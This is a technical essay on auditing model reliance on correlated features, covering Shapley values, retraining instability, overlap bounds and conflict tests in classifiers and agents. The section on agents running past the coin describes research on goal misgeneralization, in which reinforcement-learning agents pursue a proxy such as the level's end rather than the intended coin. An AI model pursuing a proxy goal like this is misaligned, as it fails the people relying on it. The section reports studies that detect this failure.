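If the rescaled features are jointly normal, the altered rows from Gaussian conditional reliance provably have the same distribution as the real rows. A matching result has been proved for the knockoffs.

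They then reran the ten-feature test. The correct conditional importance of features 1 and 2 is 0.1667 each when they are independent and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. Unrestricted permutation left the scores near the independent value for linear models and neural networks and inflated them for forests. Gaussian conditional reliance and knockoffs gave scores close to the correct value for linear models and networks, but the scores for forests varied more. The two ALE indices did worse, as one was far from the correct values and the other gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as if they had been independent.

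The restrictions made a much bigger difference on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. In a linear regression with interaction terms, unrestricted permutation gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, a score of about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so if the loss was squared error, the model with ZN shuffled predicted far worse than always guessing the mean would. Gaussian conditional reliance lowered the score to 0.72, but knockoffs lowered it only to 54. A random forest trained on the same data was barely affected, although forests had been affected most in the ten-feature test, so it is hard to predict which kind of model will extrapolate badly.

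These methods repair the score by removing the inputs that could tell an A-reader from a B-reader. In the ten-feature test, the correct importance at a correlation of 0.9 was a fifth of its value under independence, though the weights in the equation had not changed. We can work out the rest of the decline in the loan case. Suppose a share ε of the applicants are mismatched, split evenly between the two kinds. If we shuffle residence among people at the same branch, a person's residence changes with probability 2ε(1 − ε), compared with one half under an unrestricted shuffle. The correlation is ρ = 1 − 2ε, so the restricted score is

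$$R_A^{\text{cond}}=4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,R_A=(1-\rho^2)\,R_A$$

where R_A is the unrestricted score. If 20 of the 10,000 applicants are mismatched, the A-reader scores 0.004 for residence and 0 for the branch. The scores still differ, and dividing by 1 − ρ² brings back the 0.5, but the whole result now rests on the decisions about 20 people. When ρ reaches 1, both scores are zero and the correction means dividing zero by zero. Gaussian conditional reliance fails in the same way, because the branch predicts residence without error and there are no errors left to shuffle.

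All that a restricted shuffle can still show at that point is the joint figure of 0.5, by moving the two features together.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over whether to use interventional or conditional Shapley values is partly about what an explanation is for. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is right in general. In their terms, interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data.

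Chen and colleagues' best case for conditional values comes from cancer research. A biologist who trains a model to predict how tumors respond to a drug usually wants to know which genes to test next and doesn't care about the model itself. If two genes are nearly interchangeable in the data, both are worth testing. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. At every point in the list, ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

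The best case for interventional values comes from lending. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model ignores won't help. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

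The design of each experiment favors the kind of value that did better in it. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which equals the change in the output when we set the feature to its average. The gene experiment scored the values by how well they identified genes that drive the response, even if the fitted model didn't use those genes. So the experiments illustrate the two purposes well, but they don't show that one kind of value is more accurate than the other.

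Critics object that conditional values can give credit to features the model never sees. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a share of the conditional credit because it is correlated with the inputs. The researchers suggest this could help detect discrimination by proxy, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the proxies. In the loan case, conditional values would draw attention to residence when the bank runs a B-reader. But they would give residence the same 0.25 if the model read it directly, so an auditor cannot use them to determine whether the model reads residence directly.

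The opposite complaint about interventional values is that they depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in their Boston regression. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, on a scale where the average is about 22.5, the property-tax feature received a Shapley value of 448. The calculation included predictions as low as −1,000. Such a value doesn't help explain house prices, but it is informative about the regression, whose predictions evidently become extreme when one feature changes without the others.

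The interventional version suits an auditor who wants to know which feature a model relies on, because that question is about the model. It requires query access, and it weights extrapolated outputs as heavily as any others. The conditional version can't replace it when the correlation is 1, because its formula then splits credit evenly between the two features, regardless of which one the model uses.

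### Retraining and the coin flip

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make the broader claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do. A *stable* ranking stays the same after retraining, and a *complete* ranking has no ties. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second.

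The loan models are enough to prove the theorem. Interventional scores rank residence first for the A-reader and the branch first for the B-reader. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

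To see how often this matters in practice, they surveyed 77 public data sets. On each, they trained 20 boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seeds, and compared the Shapley rankings of pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable. They regard this as a lower bound, because 20 models may miss some unstable pairs. But the criterion can also overcount unstable data sets. If the true rate of disagreement for a pair is 5%, there is still about a 7.5% chance that three or more of 20 models disagree with the majority, and a data set with hundreds of features has many pairs. This may partly explain why the unstable share rose from 35% among data sets with fewer than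 20 features to 93% among the rest.

Correlated features swap places in importance rankings only if they are also similarly useful. Two measurements of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in nearly half of the comparisons between retrained models. In a set of LendingClub loans, however, three correlated pairs of features never swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other. Features that are copies of each other are always similarly useful.

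Caraker and colleagues propose retraining the model many times and averaging the importance scores, accepting ties where the features are interchangeable. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of swaps within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the pair of tumor measurements, the swap rate fell only from about 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so this may just mean that there were no other averages to compare. Under their formula, reaching a 5% swap rate takes about 120 models.

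Scores averaged over many models describe the training procedure that produced them. Suppose the bank's procedure yields an A-reader half the time and a B-reader otherwise. The average scores will be 0.25 for each feature, the same as for a single AND model, even though the procedure never produces a model that uses both features. If the deployed model is an A-reader, the average wrongly suggests that it also uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge the distinction between describing a procedure and describing a single model. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

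They are less careful about audits. They conclude that when a proxy for a protected trait is correlated with an innocent feature of similar importance, an audit of a single model by Shapley values will flag the proxy with probability one half, and they call the audit conclusion "a coin flip." But the probability in the theorem is over training runs, so two auditors who reach opposite conclusions after retraining have examined two different models, and both may be right about the one they examined.

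Their own experiments bear this out. They trained one neural network on the tumor data and computed its Shapley values 20 times, each time with a different random sample of 50 background cases. The two tumor measurements never swapped places. When they trained 20 networks instead, the same pair swapped at a rate of 40%. Across all 435 pairs of features, recomputing the scores for the fixed network made 11% unstable, and 4% with larger background samples, compared with 87% for retraining. So the scores of a fixed model are mostly repeatable, and for the pair in question they were entirely so. (Repeatable scores can still mislead. Conditional Shapley values would return 0.25 and 0.25 for the loan model every time.)

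The result matters to people affected by a model's decisions. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 retrained models, 43% of the refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used. Each reason may have been accurate for its own model, but a bank that retrains regularly cannot assume that last quarter's audit still holds, even if only the random seed has changed.

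When an auditor has only the log and trains a stand-in model on it, the stand-in's random seed may determine whether residence or branch gets the higher importance score, because the two columns are identical. Of ten auditors with the same log, five could find residence more important and five could find branch more important.

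## How much separate variation is needed, and what can be bounded without it

Suppose the bank's software recommends the home branch but doesn't require it, and a few applicants go elsewhere. The log then contains some mismatched records, and the auditor can check what the model did with them. How much the auditor can learn depends on how many mismatched records there are, which kinds of mismatch they contain, and what else is unusual about those applicants.

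### Counting mismatched records

Let ε be the share of applications that are mismatched, split evenly between the two kinds. The correlation between A and B is then 1 − 2ε, as before. Even at a correlation of 0.99, ε is 0.005, so a log of 10,000 applications should contain about 50 mismatches.

If mismatches occur independently, a log of n records contains none with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. The auditor usually wants at least one mismatch of each kind. Each kind occurs half as often, so a 95% chance of seeing both takes about 7.4/ε records.

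| Correlation | Mismatches per 10,000 records | Records needed to see one mismatch | Records needed to see both kinds | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 60 | 150 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 600 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 500 |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons for bounding the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If it has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n. For a log of 10,000 applications without a mismatch, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.9994 to 1. The rule assumes that the applications are independent. If people only apply elsewhere during the week when branch 7 is closed for repairs, a log that misses that week will contain no mismatches, however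 long it is.

If the model has more inputs or some randomness, the auditor has to average over noise, and the last column of the table becomes relevant. The *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − r²), is the variance of a regression coefficient when two features have correlation r, divided by its variance when they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, so the auditor needs about 50 times as many records to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features. With the same number of records, the standard error is about seven times as large.

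The auditor mostly wants to know the difference between the two coefficients, which is even harder to estimate. For a linear model with noise variance σ² and features scaled to have variance 1, Caraker and colleagues give the lower limit

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_A-\hat\beta_B)\;\ge\;\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

In the loan case 1 − ρ is 2ε, so the right side becomes σ²/(nε), where nε is the number of mismatched records. With fifty mismatches, the auditor can therefore estimate the difference between the coefficients as precisely from a log of 10,000 records as from a log of a million. The sum of the coefficients, by contrast, gets easier to estimate as the correlation rises.

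### Interventions that only partly separate the features

Sometimes an auditor can influence one feature but cannot stop the other from changing with it. For example, the bank might write to some customers to suggest a different branch, and most of them might ignore the letter. Caraker and colleagues calculate a sample size for such cases. Their calculation is meant for the effects of two features on a real-world outcome, but it also works for a model's output.

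Suppose the output is a weighted sum of A and B plus noise. Either A has the weight β + δ and B has β − δ, or the other way round. The auditor moves A by one unit, and B follows by ρ_post units on average, where ρ_post is the correlation that remains after the intervention. The output then changes by β_A + ρ_post β_B, and the two possibilities differ in this respect by only 2δ(1 − ρ_post). The number of samples needed is

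$$n\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\sigma\,(z_\alpha+z_\eta)}{2\delta\,(1-\rho_{\text{post}})}\right)^{2}$$

where z_α and z_η depend on how often the auditor is willing to make each of the two possible errors. With σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and error rates of 5% and 20%, a complete separation needs about 25 samples. A remaining correlation of 0.9 raises that to about 2,500, and one of 0.99 to about 250,000.

The formula overestimates how many samples are needed if the auditor also records the resulting value of B, because its proof considers only how the output responds to A. A regression on both features has the variance given above, which grows with 1/(1 − ρ) rather than its square. At a remaining correlation of 0.99, about 1,200 samples would then be enough.

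### Which mismatches are informative

Suppose the log contains a resident of district 7 who applied at another branch, and the model refused. Then f(1, 0) = 1, which rules out the B-reader and AND but leaves the A-reader and OR. The model's reliance on A, which could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.5, must now lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Only the model's decision on a nonresident who applied at branch 7 can distinguish the two remaining possibilities. Fifty mismatches of one kind are therefore less informative than one of each if the model has only these two inputs. But a single cell may be enough for a particular decision. If the bank is about to close branch 7, whether the model will refuse that branch's customers from district 7 depends only on f(1, 0).

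When a model has more inputs, some mismatches between A and B reveal very little about which one it uses. Suppose the model also uses income and approves everyone who earns above a certain amount, wherever they live and apply. A mismatched applicant who earns more than that would be approved whether the model used A or B. The useful mismatches are at incomes where the model refuses applicants at (1, 1) and approves those at (0, 0).

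The auditor does not need to know whether any of these people repaid. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting a model's squared error in two. Let h be the model's output, y the true answer, and h̄ the output averaged over the suspect feature while the legitimate information stays the same. If the suspect feature tells us nothing more about y in deployment, then

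$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term measures reliance on the suspect feature. It does not contain y, so an auditor can compute it on the day of the decision, years before the loans fall due. If A and B varied independently and the branch were the suspect feature, the term would be 0.25 for the B-reader, 0.125 for AND and OR, and 0 for the A-reader.

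Labels do matter when one of the two features is the correct answer itself. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for shortcuts in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" tended to accompany contradictions. The screening step uses labels to find examples that contain such a cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. It then checks whether the model still predicts the associated label more often than it does without the cue.

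### False mismatches and third features

Errors in recording the features produce false mismatches between them. This problem doesn't arise if the log contains exactly the fields the model read, but auditors often have to reconstruct features, for example by labeling images or joining the log to another database.

Suppose the auditor's address file is wrong about residence for 1% of applicants, while the model used the right addresses. In a log of 10,000 applicants with 50 real mismatches between residence and branch, the auditor will find about 150, of which 100 are false. For example, the file might wrongly place an outsider who applied at another branch in district 7. The model approved this person, so it seems to have ignored residence and followed the branch. It also seems to follow the branch when the file wrongly moves a refused resident out of the district. Even if the bank runs an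 A-reader, two thirds of the apparent mismatches will point to a B-reader. Errors in one feature make the model seem to rely on the other, which biases the audit toward the feature with the cleaner records. The auditor can mostly fix this by checking the 150 apparent mismatches by hand, rather than all 10,000 records.

Real mismatches can also mislead, because applicants whose district and branch don't match often differ from other applicants in other ways. District 7 residents who apply across town may be commuters with higher incomes. If the model approves them because of their incomes, it will appear to rely on the branch. The auditor can compare them with matched applicants who have the same income, if the log contains any. This fails when matched and mismatched applicants never share a value of the third feature. If every mismatched applicant applied online and every matched applicant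 applied in person, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the model approved District 7 residents who applied across town because of the branch or because of the online form.

Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their screening step as a reason to test further. They point out that something else about the examples could have raised the rate of predictions, so they edit the cue out of individual texts and see whether the prediction changes. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten cues that predicted labels in the training data, and that RoBERTa, a related model, used six. They did not confirm that either model used a combination of words that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

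### Overlap and where to find it

All of this requires overlap, which statisticians also call *positivity*. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) describes a violation as a subgroup that never receives one of the treatments or receives it too rarely. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*. In a *structural* violation, the combination lies outside the support, as in the original loan log. In a *practical* violation, the combination can occur but is so rare that the estimate comes mostly from the form of the fitted model. An auditor with three mismatches and a regression on twenty other features has a practical violation, even though the software will still return an estimate.

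High correlation makes practical violations more common because even small changes lead outside the region where data are plentiful. In the pesticide data that Koo and colleagues study, five of seven pesticide classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. Lowering exposure to one class while keeping the rest fixed soon produces combinations that hardly anyone in the data experienced.

A common remedy is *trimming*, which means discarding the records that have no counterparts. Another is to ask about a milder change that stays within the data. Both alter the question, and in the original loan log trimming would discard everyone. It is usually better to look for mismatches elsewhere:

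- *Other sites.* Another region of the bank may use the same model without routing applications by address. The auditor should confirm that it really is the same model.
- *Later periods.* The features may come apart when the bank reorganizes its branches, though the bank may also update the model around the same time.
- *Rare subgroups.* People who moved house shortly before applying may have an address in one district and a branch in another, but they may be unusual in other ways.
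- *Targeted collection.* If the bank can search its archive for addresses and branches that disagree, the auditor can request those records alone.

Choosing records by their features does not bias what the auditor learns about f(1, 0), which is the model's output for exactly those features, but choosing them by outcome does. For instance, a file of complaints from mismatched applicants will contain mostly people the model refused, who may be a small share of all mismatched applicants.

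### An audit of heart recordings

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) used natural variation to audit pretrained networks that turn an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into a list of numbers. A simple classifier, called a head, uses these numbers to predict whether the ECG is normal. The numbers also contain traces of the recording device. At one site, 82% of ECGs from one of the two most common devices were normal, compared with 29% from the other, so a head could do fairly well just by recognizing the device.

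The researchers left the head and the 8,888 ECGs as they were and changed only how much each ECG counted. An ECG with diagnosis y and device u received the weight

$$\omega(y,u)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(y,u)}{\hat p(y,u)}$$

where p̂ is the share of that combination in the held-out data and π is the share the researchers wanted. By choosing π they could keep the natural link between device and diagnosis, remove it or reverse it, without changing the overall share of either device or either diagnosis. This requires p̂ to be above zero wherever π is. On the original loan log, reversing the link between residence and branch would mean dividing by zero.

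A few ECGs for each combination of device and diagnosis would not have been enough either, because each ECG would have received a very large weight. The researchers required at least 75 per combination in each of five held-out groups, and the smallest combination had 83. No ECG's weight exceeded 5.31 times the average. Even so, the roughly 1,800 ECGs in the worst group's reversed data were only as informative as 756 equally weighted ones.

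They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a head correctly ranks a random normal ECG against a random abnormal one. With the ECGFounder network, the head scored 0.943 under the natural link and 0.878 when the link was reversed. But reweighting also changes which patients count most, which can make the task harder for any head. So they trained a control head on data weighted to make device and diagnosis unrelated, and its score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.895. They attribute only the excess fall, 0.023 when calculated from unrounded scores, to reliance on the link. An auditor who couldn't retrain the head would have seen only the fall of 0.065 and might have attributed all of it to that reliance.

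A second network, CLEF-Small, had an excess of 0.060. The procedure evidently does not find reliance in every case. At another site, two devices had almost no link with diagnosis, and the excess was 0.00007, far below the 0.01 that the researchers required to report reliance.

As a remedy, they also tested deleting the part of the network's numbers that best distinguished the devices. For ECGFounder, this removed 91% of the excess and lowered AUROC by 0.004, within their limit of 0.01, so they certified the remedy. For CLEF-Small, it removed 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, evidently because the deleted part also carried information about the heart. They refused to certify the remedy for that model but still reported the reliance.

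The hospital used the two devices in different years and for different kinds of patients, so the device was not the only thing that varied. A head that saw only age, sex and recording year had an excess of 0.061, more than the head on ECGFounder. Among ECGs from 1990 to 1999, ECGFounder's excess was 0.014, only 0.004 above that of the head with age, sex and year. Among ECGs validated by a person, it was 0.002. The smallest cells in these two subsets had 56 and 7 ECGs, below the minimum, so the researchers reported these results only as sensitivity checks. They conclude that the head relies on something associated with the device, which may be the period or the patients rather than the hardware. The loan auditor would face the same difficulty if most of the mismatched applications came from one unusual year.

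### Bounds when a cell stays empty

If no mismatches turn up anywhere, the auditor can still make an assumption about the model and work out what follows. In the loan case, the model's reliance on A is (1 − v + u)/4, where u = f(1, 0) and v = f(0, 1), so any limit on u and v gives a limit on reliance. Both u and v can be fractions, because the bank's model might refuse mismatched applicants with some probability.

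A natural assumption is *monotonicity*, that living in district 7 never lowers the chance of refusal and neither does applying at branch 7. Then u and v must lie between f(0, 0) and f(1, 1). These are 0 and 1, so the assumption excludes nothing, and the model's reliance on A can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Monotonicity helps more when the logged outputs are less extreme. If matched applicants score 0.2 and 0.6, it reduces the upper bound on reliance from 0.35 to 0.2. The lower bound is still 0, so monotonicity alone can't establish that the model uses A.

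Koo and colleagues instead assume a limit, L, on how fast the output can change, which is known as *Lipschitz continuity*. The output at an unobserved point can then differ from the output at an observed point by at most L times the distance between them. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses the same idea in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new decision rule would perform from records made under an old one.

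Suppose that flipping one feature in the loan case can change the output by at most L = 0.6. The cell (1, 0) is one flip away from (0, 0), where the output is 0, so u is at most 0.6. It is also one flip from (1, 1), where the output is 1, so u is at least 0.4. The same bounds hold for v, so the model's reliance on A must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. For other values of L, the interval runs from (1 − L)/2 to L/2.

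| Largest change per flip (L) | Possible values of u and v | Reliance on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.5 | None | The log contradicts the assumption |

Almost all of this apparent progress comes from the assumption. Any L below 1 rules out the A-reader, because its output changes from 0 to 1 when residence flips. It also rules out the B-reader, AND and OR. By choosing 0.6, the auditor has assumed that the model gives mismatched applicants a middling chance of refusal, although it gives no one in the log such a chance. The log can refute only values of L below 0.5, because the output changes by 1 in total over the two flips from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

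A limit of this kind is easier to defend for a smooth score than for a yes-or-no decision, and easier still if documentation shows that no single field can move the score by more than a certain amount. Otherwise, it makes sense to report the interval for a range of limits, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on them. Koo and colleagues did this when they reanalyzed data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers. Methods that assumed overlap had suggested that some of the policies studied would be protective, but the data no longer supported that conclusion once the researchers allowed the outcome to vary even modestly outside the well-populated region.

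An auditor who prefers a single number can get one from a *minimum-norm* rule, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. Giles used this rule, which gives A and B 0.5 each. Many regression penalties have the same effect. *A Component Lasso* (2013) cites a proof that the elastic net, which penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients, gives identical features equal coefficients. According to *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), strictly convex penalties tend to group related features in this way, but the lasso, which penalizes only absolute values, does not. The lasso penalty is the same for coefficients of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5.

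The equal split also depends on the units of each column. If the bank had coded the branch as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the minimum-norm rule would attribute 99% of the difference between approval and refusal to the branch and 1% to residence, even though the applicants and decisions were the same. An equal split is evidence about the bank's model only if the auditor knows that the bank fitted a linear model with such a penalty and knows how it scaled the columns.

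## Tests on inputs where the features conflict

An auditor with query access can test the empty cells instead of making assumptions about them, by inventing one mismatched applicant of each kind and submitting both to the bank's model. From the two decisions, u and v, the auditor can tell which of the four models the bank runs. This is a *conflict test*, a test on mismatched inputs, where models that use different features give different answers.

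Most models have more than two inputs and some have noisy outputs, so testing one applicant of each kind is rarely enough. Researchers submit many mismatched inputs and count how often the model's answers agree with each candidate feature, which they usually call a *cue*. They often train the models themselves, using matched inputs, so they know the training data favored neither feature. An auditor can skip that step because the bank has already trained its model.

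### Pigeons and a red triangle

The design comes from animal psychology. *La atención en el pichón después de 50años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes in detail an experiment with two pigeons that George Reynolds published in 1961. For three minutes at a time, a lit key showed either a white triangle on a red background or a white circle on a green background. Pecking the key occasionally brought food when it showed the triangle on red, but never when it showed the circle on green. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped giving food and showed the birds each shape on black and each color without a shape. One bird pecked more at the triangle, and the other pecked more at plain red. Neither pecked much at the circle or at green.

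Reynolds used B. F. Skinner's definition of attention, under which an animal attends to an aspect of a stimulus if changing that aspect systematically changes the animal's behavior. This is nearly the same as defining reliance by a change in output. The birds relied on different features after the same training, in which triangle and red were perfectly correlated. Reynolds did not explain the difference. In another experiment, he put a lamp beside the key and rewarded pecking at triangles when the lamp was green and at red when the lamp was yellow. Color then controlled the birds' pecking only under the yellow lamp, so a test under the green lamp alone would have missed their reliance on color.

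Strictly speaking, Reynolds ran an *element test*, because he showed each feature without the other. A conflict test would have shown a triangle on green. The difference matters because a bird may know more about a feature than it reveals by pecking when that feature is shown alone. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained birds on the same two displays, and every bird followed color in the test without food. They then rewarded the birds for distinguishing the separate parts. According to Vila and Monroy, the speed at which the birds learned this showed that shape could also control their pecking. The equivalent in a neural network would be a feature that the model uses internally but does not rely on.

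Another weakness of element tests is that a model may score poorly on images with only one element because such images are unfamiliar, not because it ignores that element. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) trained small networks to sort black-and-white images into three classes. Each image contained a scatter of dots and three symbols, and either was enough to identify the class. A network trained on both scored 96% on images with only the dots and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. It seems to have ignored the symbols, but its low score could also be partly due to never having seen an image without dots. Unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy a lot. A network trained only on symbols got every such image right, but it scored just 68% when the images also contained dots, although the symbols were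 as informative as before.

Wolnitza and Dellen also had a test that avoids this problem. They made images containing both cues, with the dots indicating the wrong class in 23% of them. The network trained on both cues scored about 76% on these images, almost exactly what it would score if it used only the dots.

### Scoring the answers against each feature

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) turned the design into a general procedure for deep neural networks (DNNs). Each image has K features, such as color and shape, and each feature has L possible values, numbered 1 to L. The *diagonal* training set contains only images whose feature values all have the same number, which is also the correct label. If color 1 is red and shape 1 is a square, every red object in training is a square with the label 1. A network can label all of these images correctly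 by learning only the colors or only the shapes.

After training, the researchers test the network on every combination, including blue squares. They score the same answers K times, each time treating a different feature as the correct label. The score for feature k is its *unbiased accuracy*,

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big]$$

where X with its subscripts is an image that has those feature values. A network that goes entirely by color scores 1 for color and 1/L for every other feature. It always answers with the number of the color, and across all combinations that number equals the number of the shape in one case out of L. No network can therefore score 1 for two features at once.

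In the loan case L is 2, and the unbiased accuracies for residence and branch are (3 + u − v)/4 and (3 − u + v)/4. Each is the corresponding reliance, R_A or R_B, plus one half. The A-reader scores 1 for residence and 0.5 for branch, while AND and OR each score 0.75 for both. With a yes-or-no output, every decision about a mismatched applicant also agrees with exactly one of the two features, so a model that used only income would still seem to follow residence for some applicants and the branch for others. With three or more possible answers, an answer can match neither feature, which would alert the auditor.

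Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet (a standard design for images) and a Vision Transformer ten times each, from different random starting points. For one set of experiments they used DSprites, a collection of simple drawn objects, with color added and three values per feature. All three networks scored close to 100% for color. The feedforward network and the transformer scored about 33% for scale, shape and orientation, as the formula predicts for a network that uses color alone. The ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

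The other experiments used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity, and limited each feature to two values. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no feature dominated as color had. When the researchers left out the strongest feature, the networks relied most on scale for the drawn objects and on gender for the faces.

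None of the three labeled features accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched faces. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found another, unlabeled shortcut. This is plausible for photographs, but the scores alone don't prove it. A network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would also get every matched face right, and it would score 0.75 on each feature. An auditor could tell the two explanations apart by comparing a network's answers on faces that share the same three labels. A majority vote would give these faces the same answer, so any differences would have to come from something else in the photographs.

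The procedure can only score features for which someone has labels, so it needs a good list of candidates. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) draws such a list from existing annotations in a benchmark for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. For each kind of object, it ranks the other kinds by how strongly they tend to appear with it, and calls the top five its partners. A question about an object that is absent from the picture counts as misleading if at least two of its partners are present. The benchmark sets the proportion of misleading questions by design and publishes the answers of 40 models to every question. An auditor could use the same method on any data with annotations, but it would miss any shortcut the annotators didn't record.

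### Agents that run past the coin

Conflict tests also work for systems that act instead of classifying. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going for the coin and going to the end were the same thing in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

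The result changed greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. But there is no general threshold. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze and varied the cheese's position around the upper right corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

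Both findings concern training, but they also matter to an auditor, because the training data may have included mismatched cases even if the audit log has none. A few such cases may have taught the model to use one feature and not the other, and its scores on matched inputs would probably not show this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels on which the intended goal and a substitute differed. In two of its three games, agents did well on levels where the two coincided, regardless of that share.

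An agent can also collect a coin by accident, because the coin may lie on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a script that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it pursued the coin. To account for accidental pickups, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even the agents trained without any variation missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used a similar baseline for a small maze with two objects. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as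 a full preference.

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the agent might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A separate component of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall. Only a test that separated moving right from reaching the wall could have revealed that this component had learned something different from the one that chose the agent's actions.

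### When one feature is easier to see

If one of two conflicting features is faint, a model may follow the other because it cannot detect the first. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it relied more on color than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later noticed that shrinking the agent's input image had made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. When they redrew both objects so that they were always visible to the agent, their first agent still chose the gem more often, so visibility wasn't the whole explanation.

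The best-known conflict test for image classifiers has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It uses 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some shapes, including the keyboard, were also unrecognizable. A network's answer to such an image is weak evidence of which feature it would rely on if both were clear.

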